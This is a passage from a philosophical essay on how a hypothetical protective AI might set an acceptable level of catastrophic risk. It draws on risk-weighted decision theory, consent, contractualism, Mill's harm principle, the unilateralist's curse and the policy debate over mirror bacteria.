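He begins with two people who will exist either way, Afryea and Beom-seok, who each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would raise one of them to 11 and reduce the other to 0. The toss is certain to increase their total welfare from 10 to 11, so someone who applies a shared risk function to the total, as Pettigrew does, should toss the coin. But if both have *r*(*p*) = *p*², each values an even chance of 11 at 2.75 and would refuse. Anyone who wanted to respect their attitudes would add up the two personal scores, which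 come to 5.5 with the toss and 10 without it, and would not toss the coin.

A personal score requires a number for the person's welfare in every possible outcome, but someone who is never born has no level of welfare, not even zero, just as logic has no temperature (an analogy Mogensen credits to Broome). So a person who might not exist has no score to add.

The AI could count only people who will exist whatever it does, but that leaves out the distant generations Buchak wanted to protect. Or it could calculate personal scores within each possible population and then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen gives a case where this goes wrong. Adding a third person with a life worth living to one of three outcomes, without affecting anyone else, lowers the overall score from 6.67 to 4.55. The extra person makes two outcomes contain the same people, so the method treats those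 outcomes as one group and discounts for risk twice.

If Mogensen is right, the AI could still respect the attitudes of the eight billion people alive today, but it couldn't justify a stricter tolerance level as a way of respecting the attitudes of people in the year 3000. There might be other reasons to be cautious with the distant future, but these would reflect the judgment of whoever set the AI's goals.

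### Choosing without knowing who you are

Buchak's 2017 paper also applies risk aversion to fairness. It considers how people would choose between policies behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing which of the affected people they are. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximize expected utility, which leads to the policy with the highest average welfare. The philosopher John Rawls thought they couldn't assign probabilities and should protect the worst-off position. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but has everyone choose with the most cautious reasonable attitude. This gives more weight to the interests of people who are worse off, while still giving some weight to everyone's. A protective AI that used this method would give a dying patient's interest in a cure more weight than a healthy person's interest in a slightly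 higher income.

Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) shows that the method can go badly wrong when a policy's results are uncertain. Nebel considers two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. Everyone's risk function is *p*². Three of his policies, relabeled here, illustrate the problem.

| Policy | Welfare in state 1 (Cat, Dan) | Welfare in state 2 (Cat, Dan) | Score behind the veil |
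|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 30 |
| D | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 30 |
| E | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 |

An AI choosing from behind the veil would pick policy E. But C is better than E in both states, by 32 to 31, under Buchak's own standard of fairness, which here gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off one. Cat and Dan would also both prefer D to E, since D has a risk-weighted score of 32 for each of them and E only 31. These conflicts arise because the veil treats uncertainty about who you are and uncertainty about what will happen as a single lottery.

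Buchak could apply her standard without the veil of ignorance, but Nebel shows that the two obvious ways of doing so each keep one of the faults. One can override what everybody prefers, and the other can select a policy that is worse in every state.

His examples depend on some people faring better than others. If everyone lives or dies together, and all are equally well off if they live, the three methods agree. The criticism therefore matters little for a pure choice about extinction among existing people, but it matters more for the laboratory, where some patients gain a great deal and everyone else shares the danger.

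Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticizes the assumption of equal chances, but only for Rawls's question of what principles should govern a society's basic institutions. To calculate your chances of ending up rich or poor under each principle, you would have to know how many rich and poor people it would produce. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this in advance, because it depends on technology, natural resources, what jobs people want and much else. Even if someone could, he thinks the information shouldn't be used, because the principles chosen would then depend on the circumstances of a particular society, and basic principles of justice should apply to people simply as moral persons.

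A protective AI with permanent power over everyone would arguably be one of those basic institutions. If so, Weithman's objection would count against setting its risk tolerance by imagining that one has an equal chance of being anybody. He deliberately leaves aside Buchak's principle about choosing for a stranger, so his objection doesn't apply to the advice to use ice on the sore shoulder.

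## Asking each person for consent

Someone who sets the tolerance level while imagining they could be anyone still decides for everyone. The protective AI could instead ask each person, and treat a risk as acceptable only if everyone exposed to it agrees to take it.

### Where consent works

Medicine already asks each person for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient or research participant can veto some interventions, even against the will of many expert physicians. Plato argued that people should leave government to those able to govern, just as a sick man must go to the physician, but modern medical ethics rejects that deference in medicine too.

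Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defense of a state limited to protecting people's rights, argues more generally that each person has a boundary others may not cross, but that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." A mountaineer can accept the risk of a climb without exposing her neighbors to it. She also knows roughly how dangerous the mountain is, and she can stay at home.

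Under those conditions, nobody needs a common tolerance level. Each patient can decide for herself whether to try an experimental treatment, and the AI only has to make sure that she understands the odds and that nobody has pressured her. (If the treatment could infect her visitors, her own consent would no longer be enough.)

### Eight billion vetoes

Nobody can divide up a risk of extinction like this, and the same problem arises with much smaller risks. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone exposed to a risk must agree to it, anyone in town can forbid you to drive, and you can forbid them to heat their houses with coal. The result is "a society of stalemates." With eight billion people, unanimity is nearly impossible even if almost everyone agrees. If each person independently had a one in a billion chance of refusing, all eight billion would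 agree only about once in 3,000 attempts.

The vetoes would stop the protective AI as well. Patients could veto closing the laboratory, because that leaves them exposed to a disease the research might have cured. Neck tags expose everyone to the danger of tyranny, and doing nothing exposes everyone to whatever the laboratory releases. The AI has to choose one of these options, and whichever it chooses, it will lack somebody's consent.

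Requiring permission only for new risks, as a defender might propose, would make the decision depend on whether the laboratory is already running. One neighbor could veto its opening, but once it was running, one patient could veto its closure, even though the risks and benefits are the same.

Exempting tiny risks from the need for permission would help, but Nozick couldn't find a principled way to decide how tiny they must be. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, and requiring permission only if the result is at least as large as the smallest harm that would violate someone's rights if it were certain. If that harm is the theft of one cent and a life is worth $10 million, people could impose any chance of death below one in a billion on each other without asking. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing anything, even a pin, violates a right, so it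 has no smallest harm from which to derive the limit. Many acts that each fall below the limit could also be dangerous together.

### Paying people instead of asking them

Nozick lets people cross some boundaries without permission if they compensate whoever is affected. Full compensation leaves someone no worse off than if the act had never happened. Compensating people instead of asking first makes most sense when asking is impossible or very expensive, for example because nobody can tell who the victim will be.

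He doesn't think payment can always replace permission. If a stranger announced that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month in fear. Under a system that allowed this, many people would be afraid, and those who escaped injury would get nothing for their fear. Paying victims just enough to make up for the harm also gives the person who caused it all the gains from a deal the two should have negotiated.

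A promise to compensate the victims of extinction is worthless, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Nozick recognizes that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that allows it only with compensation amounts to a ban. He offers a partial solution for ordinary deaths. If victims' estates will receive compensation, people can sell their rights to it while they are alive, to a company that buys many such rights, and enjoy the money. This doesn't work for extinction, because the company would be destroyed too and so would pay nothing for those rights.

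The laboratory could instead pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. At $10 million per life, a one in a million risk of extinction would cost it $10 per person, or $80 billion in total. But spending a payment that arrives anyway isn't the same as agreeing to the risk. Someone who would have refused any sum would still get the $10 and bear the risk. Nozick says negotiation is the best way to find the right price, but it would bring back the eight billion vetoes and give everyone a reason to hold out for more. If governments funded the payments from taxes, people would on average pay as much in tax as they received.

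Nozick also thinks people can owe compensation for forbidding a risk. If they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive in order to protect themselves, they must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a manufacturer if they ban an unusually dangerous process and the manufacturer has other ways to make a living. By this reasoning, the AI could close the laboratory without paying its owners, but it might owe something to people whose ordinary activities it restricted.

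Nozick uses this principle to help explain how a private protection agency could forbid outsiders to enforce their own rights and so grow into a legitimate state. A protective AI would be in much the same position as that agency. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's justification fails at every step.

### Agreement that nobody actually gave

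Tacit consent is agreement that people show by what they do. Someone who knowingly buys a cheap house on a flood plain has arguably accepted the risk of flooding. But staying on Earth doesn't show that people accept a risk of extinction, because they have nowhere else to go. The AI could announce a tolerance level and treat silence as agreement, but many people would never hear the announcement, and anyone who did could object.

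Hypothetical consent is what people *would* agree to under suitable conditions, such as Rawls's veil of ignorance. Hansson objects that people might use different rules for choosing under risk, and that nobody has shown they would still agree. A theorist can make them agree by giving them all the same rule, as Harsanyi did with expected utility, but then the theorist's choice of rule has already determined the answer.

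### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, which holds unless something overrides it. If a larger benefit to anyone could override it, a factory could endanger its neighbors whenever its customers gained enough. If the larger benefit had to go to the person exposed, nobody could drive, since driving endangers strangers who usually gain nothing from the trip.

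Drivers can solve this problem by exchanging risks, since each of them gains from a system in which all of them may drive. Hansson also allows people to exchange different risks. You might live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives beside a factory that makes something you do use. But such a system can benefit everyone and still be unfair, for example if one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore requires "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage," where "her" means each person exposed.

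This is the most promising repair so far. A healthy woman may gain nothing from the laboratory's current project, but she might need the next cure. If every laboratory worked on diseases of the rich, a poor woman could reasonably complain that she bore the same risk of extinction for much less benefit.

The rule doesn't produce a tolerance level, though. Whether a one in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction works to a woman's advantage depends on how she weighs that risk against longer life and greater wealth. She regains her veto if her judgment decides the matter, but if someone else's does, she hasn't consented to the system, even though it may serve her interests. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary and says it needs further specification.

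### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists would ignore unreasonable refusals. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Contractualists compare these burdens one person at a time, without adding them up. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), we should save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people mild headaches.

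Contractualists disagree about whether to measure a burden before or after anyone knows how a risk turns out. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, measures it before. In one of his examples, which Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each child with one paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a separate 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

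If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would use it, even though about a thousand children will die, because beforehand it is the better choice for every child. Critics who judge the policy by its expected results would choose the safer vaccine, because some children will die from the riskier one and each of them will have a far stronger complaint than anyone with a paralyzed leg.

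Rüger objects to Frick with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Their thicker glass would stop the bullets, but the debris would disfigure the hostages, lowering their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

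Judging a risk by its results also has problems. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses debris that occasionally falls from airplanes. Suppose ten million people who never fly each have a one in a million lifetime chance of a severe injury from it. Someone will almost certainly be hurt, and on this view that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's interest in flying. Elizabeth Ashford objected that this reasoning would forbid far too much. Endörfer thinks the view is less restrictive than its critics suppose. He also thinks Frick's view has trouble explaining why society owes a farmer compensation for losing an arm to the debris, and not just for the tiny risk he bore beforehand.

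This disagreement matters less for extinction. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025), a philanthropist can either save ten patients who would otherwise die or fund AI security research that halves a one in a million risk of a disaster killing a country's 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average, and it would save about that many if each person faced a separate risk. But the disaster will kill either everyone or nobody, so the research will almost certainly make no difference. Even a contractualist who judges by results must therefore treat each person's complaint as one two-millionth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Curran concludes that both kinds of contractualist would save the patients.

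By the same reasoning, contractualism gives surprisingly weak grounds for keeping the virus laboratory closed. Suppose the laboratory's work would cure one patient who will otherwise die, but has probability *x* of killing everyone. Opening it raises the patient's chance of survival by 1 − *x* and lowers everyone else's by *x*. If only the size of each person's loss matters, and everyone would otherwise have equally long to live, the AI should open the laboratory whenever *x* is below 50 percent.

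A contractualist could avoid this conclusion by letting some complaints add up, or by counting objections to how a risk arises as well as to its size. Curran doubts that adding up only the complaints that are serious enough would help. A man should cross a slightly dangerous road to save a choking child, which suggests that a tiny risk of death is too minor to count against a nearly certain one. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) disagrees with the most popular versions of both views and argues that preventing a small risk to many people should sometimes take priority.

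### A gamble that benefits everyone

Suppose the laboratory could release a virus that spreads to everyone and adds two years to each person's life, but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone immediately.

| Years left without the virus | Expected years left with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.93 | 1.93 |
| 40 | 41.58 | 1.58 |
| 80 | 81.18 | 1.18 |

Only someone with more than 198 years left would lose by this measure. Frick accepts that we should choose an option if it has a higher expected value for every person than any alternative. If only expected years of life matter, the AI should release the virus. It could truthfully tell each person that it wasn't sacrificing them for anyone else.

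That answers an important complaint, but people can have an interest in a gamble without agreeing to it. Häggström predicted that most people would refuse a 1 percent risk even for a much longer life. Refusing can be rational. Someone with 80 years left and nearly the most cautious attitude Buchak would allow would value the gamble at slightly less than 80 years. The table also leaves out what people want for each other. A grandmother with five years left gains nearly two more, but she may care more about the 1 percent chance that her grandchildren will die.

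Now suppose the virus gives each person a *separate* 1 percent chance of death. The table is the same, but about 80 million people will die and humanity will survive. Frick's principle supports releasing either virus. A contractualist who judges by results must forbid the one with separate risks, because its victims would lose decades so that others could gain two years. But by Curran's reasoning, the same contractualist must discount complaints about the shared catastrophe to 1 percent of their strength. They would then allow the virus that might cause extinction and forbid the one that almost certainly wouldn't. To explain why the shared risk might be worse, we have to look beyond each living person's chance of a longer life.

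### Children and people not yet born

Parents can consent to surgery for their child, normally because they expect the child to benefit. If they could also refuse the virus on the child's behalf, each family would have more vetoes. Exchanging risks doesn't fully solve the problem either. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people should let each other impose normal risks of death, since everyone gains the freedom to pursue their own goals. He points out that children who die from these risks never receive a comparable benefit.

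Nobody can ask future people for consent. Scanlon's theory counts only individuals' own reasons for objecting. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, explain that the value of future lives must then rest on some interest of those people that we neglect if they never exist. But it is hard to see what interest a person who never exists could have.

Curran sets that puzzle aside and assumes that future people have claims on us. Those claims are still very weak, because we can usually change any one distant person's prospects only slightly. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion about extinction and favors the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that protects people who face malaria now.

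Future victims of a permanent tyranny would be alive to object to it. An AI that relied on individual objections might therefore guard more carefully against tyranny than against extinction, even if it thought extinction was worse.

### Separating the laboratory's risks

For some of the laboratory's risks, the acceptable level is still whatever each informed person freely accepts. Staff can decide whether the pay is worth the danger of catching a virus, provided they can't pass it on, and patients can decide whether to try the treatment.

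Nobody can accept the risk of a civilization-ending pandemic only for themselves. An AI deciding whether to open a laboratory that poses this risk must override either the people who refuse the risk or the patients who would accept it. Majority rule would at least determine which group has to give way.

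## Freely taken risks that reach other people

If everyone can veto a risk, almost nothing can go ahead. The liberal tradition instead presumes that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. A protective AI built on that principle would let the virus laboratory open without everyone's permission, unless it had a reason to close it.

### The harm principle

The classic statement of the principle is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may use force against someone only "to prevent harm to others." Under this principle, society may warn a man that his drinking will kill him, but it may not stop him for his own good.

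Risk makes the principle hard to apply. In almost every year, the laboratory harms nobody. If the AI waits for harm before it acts, there may be nobody left to protect. But if exposing people to danger already counts as harming them, the AI could justify interfering with nearly everything.

Passages in Mill support both readings. He says an act loses the protection of liberty when it brings "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to a person or the public. He also says society can bear "merely contingent" injury from conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. The laboratory endangers everyone without singling anyone out, so it could fall under either description. Mill doesn't say how likely a harm must be before the risk is definite.

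The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to fill this gap in *Harm to Others* (1984). His test weighs the probability and gravity of a harm against the value of the conduct, both to the person who wants to do it and to everyone else. A graver harm can justify a ban at a lower probability, and it is reasonable to run more risk for more valuable conduct.

Suppose the laboratory has a one in 10 million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. That amounts to 800 expected deaths a year, counting only people alive today. On Feinberg's test, the laboratory has a good case if its research saves 50,000 people a year, and none if it makes a slightly better face cream. Between those cases, someone has to use judgment, because the test has no formula for how much benefit justifies a given risk.

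The legal scholar Gregory Keating would object to weighing harms and benefits equally. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, he argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because harm undermines people's ability to run their own lives. On that view, saving slightly more lives than are lost might not be enough to justify the risk.

### Ten thousand careful laboratories

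Suppose there are 10,000 such laboratories. Each adds one in 10 million to any person's yearly risk of death, which is less than the risk of a 20-mile drive in the United States. A neighbor who complained about one of them would seem unreasonable. Together they create a yearly risk of one in 1,000 for each person, or eight million expected deaths a year.

Each laboratory adds almost exactly the same risk, whether it is the first to open or the last. Air pollution is different, because one car's exhaust does no noticeable damage and the trouble starts when there are many cars. The first laboratory already accounts for 800 expected deaths a year, and it looks harmless only because those deaths are spread over eight billion people.

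The AI could apply Feinberg's test to each laboratory separately, but the benefits don't add up the way the risks do. If 50 laboratories are looking for the same cure, the 51st will probably contribute little, though it is just as dangerous as the others. So the AI should ask what each laboratory would add to those already running. Even then, 10,000 worthwhile laboratories could together create more risk than the tolerance level allows, and the AI would need some way to divide the allowed risk among them.

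### The most optimistic person decides

So far each laboratory's risk has been a known number. In practice people have to estimate it, and they make mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that these mistakes create a problem even if everyone involved means well.

If several laboratories can each publish the virus technique, it takes only one to release it everywhere. Even if they all want what is best for the world, and each decides by whether it thinks the benefits exceed the harm, the outcome depends on the laboratory with the most optimistic estimate. The more laboratories there are, the more likely that estimate is to be much too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

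In their model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, meaning it would do more harm than good, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish.

| Laboratories able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
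|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all the laboratories rely on the same flawed study, adding more makes less difference.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from the year *On Liberty* appeared. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it was Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, who did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm." The rabbits multiplied and ruined huge areas of farmland.

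One remedy is for the laboratories to share their evidence, although that may be unwise if the evidence is itself dangerous. If they can't communicate, each could require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The laboratories could also decide by majority vote. With five laboratories and a true value of −1, voting lowers the chance of publication from 58 percent, if each decides alone, to about 3 percent.

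Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut the chance of the mistake to 16 percent, because only one person could then make it. A protective AI that took over the decision would help for the same reason. It might also estimate much better than the tallest scientist, but nobody else could correct it.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block something, because the most pessimistic person then decides. This is another reason to distrust a rule of universal consent, which would give eight billion people a veto.

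History seems to count against this argument. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a little extra recklessness. A simpler reply for existential risks is that no historical record could include a maverick who had killed everyone.

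### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently faced this problem with an organism that doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Evolution can't produce one because it would have to reverse everything at once, but a laboratory might. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that this could take 10 to 30 years.

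*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 meeting in Virginia where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, none of them immunologists, looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were at first a favorite. They might make mirror-image drugs, which could work without provoking an unwanted immune response. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalls. The foundation awarded $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, and agencies in China and Germany also funded work on mirror biology.

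Around the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study what would happen if such a bacterium escaped. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him. Over the next two years, a growing group of scientists, including Adamala, treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to refute it.

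*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December, warned about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that help trigger antibodies. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria couldn't infect a mirror one. It wouldn't necessarily starve either, since many common bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The 38 signatories couldn't rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

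They also explained why isolation wouldn't be enough. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but the bacterium might evolve to live without it, and high-containment laboratories have accidents. Even a perfectly contained bacterium would be dangerous, because someone else could copy the method and leave out the safeguards.

The signatories concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. For some of them, this meant giving up a long-standing ambition. Bhat's *Scientists Got $4 Million to Build a Doomsday Weapon (And Then Stopped)* (2025) reports that Adamala stopped her research. An article in Think Global Health reports that its writers know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

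Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington predicts that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild. Other skeptics point out that some sugars on the surfaces of cells already come in both mirror-image forms, and immune systems cope with them. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, who thinks researchers could check fairly easily, without building any mirror bacteria, whether the immune system would notice them.

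Under Feinberg's test, the case against making mirror bacteria is fairly clear, even though nobody knows the probability of disaster. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without the bacteria, so the bacteria would add little benefit, and even a very small chance of catastrophe is enough to outweigh that. The virus laboratory is a harder case because its cures might not be available any other way.

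### Where to draw the line

Voluntary restraint seems to have worked so far, but very few groups are able to attempt a mirror cell. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that further progress could make building one cheaper and simpler, and so increase the number who might try. The unilateralist's curse gets worse as that number grows. Glass, quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, can imagine a drug company that promises to build "mirror life that is completely safe" and asks everyone to trust its containment. A company could do this without greed or malice if it were more optimistic than the others.

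Participants at a 2025 conference on biotechnology signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks wouldn't be severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they wouldn't pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's research funding agency only added mirror biology to its list of topics with potential for misuse. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies still hadn't imposed a moratorium.

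Almost everyone in the debate would leave individual mirror molecules unrestricted. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes them as not a focus of concern. The dispute is about the steps between a molecule and a living cell. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.

Adamala and some others would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. She thinks anyone who had one would find the remaining steps to a mirror organism fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. He thinks a mirror ribosome is still far from a living organism. Fady would rather nobody made them,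 but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put one into a cell.

Limiting mirror-life research at an early stage would mean giving up some medicines, while limiting it only at a late stage would leave fewer obstacles for someone optimistic enough to go ahead. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, explain that governments can't wait and see because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They urge the United States to work with China on joint restraint and to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations on where to set the limits.

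### Five ways to share out the risk

A protective AI could choose among at least five kinds of rule for dangerous work.

| Rule | Liberty it leaves | Safety it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | None for the banned work, all of it elsewhere | High, if the AI can detect violations |
| License | Work that meets a set standard | As good as the licensing body's judgment |
| Compulsory insurance | Anything the laboratory can afford to insure | Good for local accidents, poor for extinction |
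| Isolation | Almost any work, in the right place | High only if neither the organism nor the method gets out |
| Tradable shares | Any work, until the total runs out | High, if the AI can measure each laboratory's risk |

A ban takes away little liberty when it is narrow and the forbidden work has little value, as with mirror bacteria. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher argued at a panel for a few clear red lines in this field instead of a sweeping framework meant to anticipate every danger. A ban on all dangerous virology would do much more harm, because patients would lose the cures that this research would produce.

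Licensing lets the valuable work continue and removes the unilateralist's curse within a country, since the most optimistic laboratory no longer decides for everyone. But Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, when the most optimistic country grants the license. A protective AI with worldwide authority could prevent that.

Insurance lets a laboratory decide whether to take a risk but makes it pay for the danger. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the fair premium is $1 million a year, and an insurer would have good reason to inspect the air filters. The fair premium for a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone would be $8 billion a year, but no insurer could pay that claim and no one would be alive to receive the money. If the AI collected the $8 billion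 itself, it would be a tax, and it would close nearly every laboratory, including many developing cures for patients who couldn't afford to pay what a cure was worth to them.

Isolation works against dangers that stay in one place. A chemical plant in a desert can explode without killing anyone outside it. But a single infected technician can carry a virus off an island, and a published method can spread without anyone leaving.

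Tradable shares deal with accumulation by capping the total risk. Suppose the AI allows the 10,000 laboratories a total risk of one in 10,000 a year, a tenth of what they create now. It could give each a share of one in 100 million. A laboratory that can cheaply make itself a hundred times safer would need only a tenth of its share, and could sell the rest to one that can't. Trading doesn't change the total allowed, and the AI doesn't have to decide whose research matters most. Someone who thinks the total is too high could buy shares and leave them unused.

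The United States has used permits of this kind to limit sulfur dioxide from power plants since 1995. A sensor in the chimney can measure those emissions, but a laboratory's risk of ending the world can only be estimated, and every seller would profit from a low estimate. Shares would also go to whoever could pay most, so a laboratory working on baldness might outbid one working on malaria. The scheme would work best for laboratories so similar that an inspector could rate them by their equipment.

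An AI could also combine the rules by banning mirror cells, licensing the virus laboratories, making them insure against ordinary outbreaks, and capping their total risk.

### Whether remote risks justify controlling everything

A libertarian will object that all these rules allow a remote chance of catastrophe to bring an act under control, and that no act is then exempt. A chemistry teacher might train a future terrorist, and parents might raise one. Mill likewise thought the government's power to prevent crimes was "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish them, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some offense easier. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms "would rule out all action" if they applied to ordinary risky conduct.

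To meet the objection, the AI needs a minimum threshold of risk, below which it leaves people alone whatever they are doing. Deciding where to set the threshold is harder, as Nozick found. If the AI ignored every risk below one in a million a year, it would ignore all 10,000 laboratories. To prevent small risks from adding up to a large one, the threshold has to be so low that the total would stay acceptable even if everyone on Earth ran a risk just below it. If the acceptable total is one in 10,000 a year, the threshold for each of eight billion people is about one in 80 trillion a year, which is far too small for anyone to estimate reliably.

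Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests judging some risks by how abnormal the harm would be instead of how probable. When a careful driver hits someone, something out of the ordinary must have happened, which may be why careful driving seems to violate nobody's rights. This approach would permit most everyday activities without relying on tiny probabilities. Unfortunately, it might also permit the laboratories, because an escape from a well-run laboratory would be abnormal too, even though 10,000 of them make an escape somewhere much more likely.

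A workable threshold might therefore apply to kinds of activity instead of single acts. The AI could interfere only if someone can describe a plausible way for that kind of activity to cause a global catastrophe, and only if all such activity together accounts for more than a stated share of the total risk allowed. It could also be required to act at the latest step that is still safe, with the lightest measure that works. Mill wanted shops to go on selling poisons but to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. Adamala and colleagues similarly ask governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

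Such a rule would leave the chemistry teacher alone and stop anyone from assembling a mirror cell. It wouldn't settle the argument about mirror ribosomes, because Adamala and Zhu disagree about how much more work it would take to get from a ribosome to a living cell.

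## Deciding by vote and public deliberation

Adamala and Zhu know as much about mirror biology as almost anyone, and they still disagree about where research on it should stop. A protective AI could put such questions to a vote among the people who would bear the risk.

### The case for a democratic limit

Cremer and Kemp make the best-known case for deciding by vote and public deliberation in *Democratising Risk* (2024), revised from their 2021 paper of the same name. They argue that research on existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach," which combines maximizing total welfare, great concern for the distant future, and the hope that people will become something better than human. Under this approach, a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology counts as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They concede that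 an unpopular view may be correct, but think relying on it alone is too risky.

The researchers are also a small group with similar backgrounds. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires, and moral philosophers of one school dominate the top of the field. Cremer and Kemp don't think such a group should decide which risks humanity takes.

They give three reasons for democracy. Humanity's survival is a shared project, so anyone who excludes some people's views needs a very good argument. Diverse groups also solve problems better than uniform groups of more able individuals, according to a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Finally, voters guard against extreme plans, since they are unlikely to let anyone sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of an intergalactic utopia.

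The second reason is the weakest. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial and tells us little about real groups. Even a sound theorem about finding correct answers might not help set the tolerance level, because there may be no correct level.

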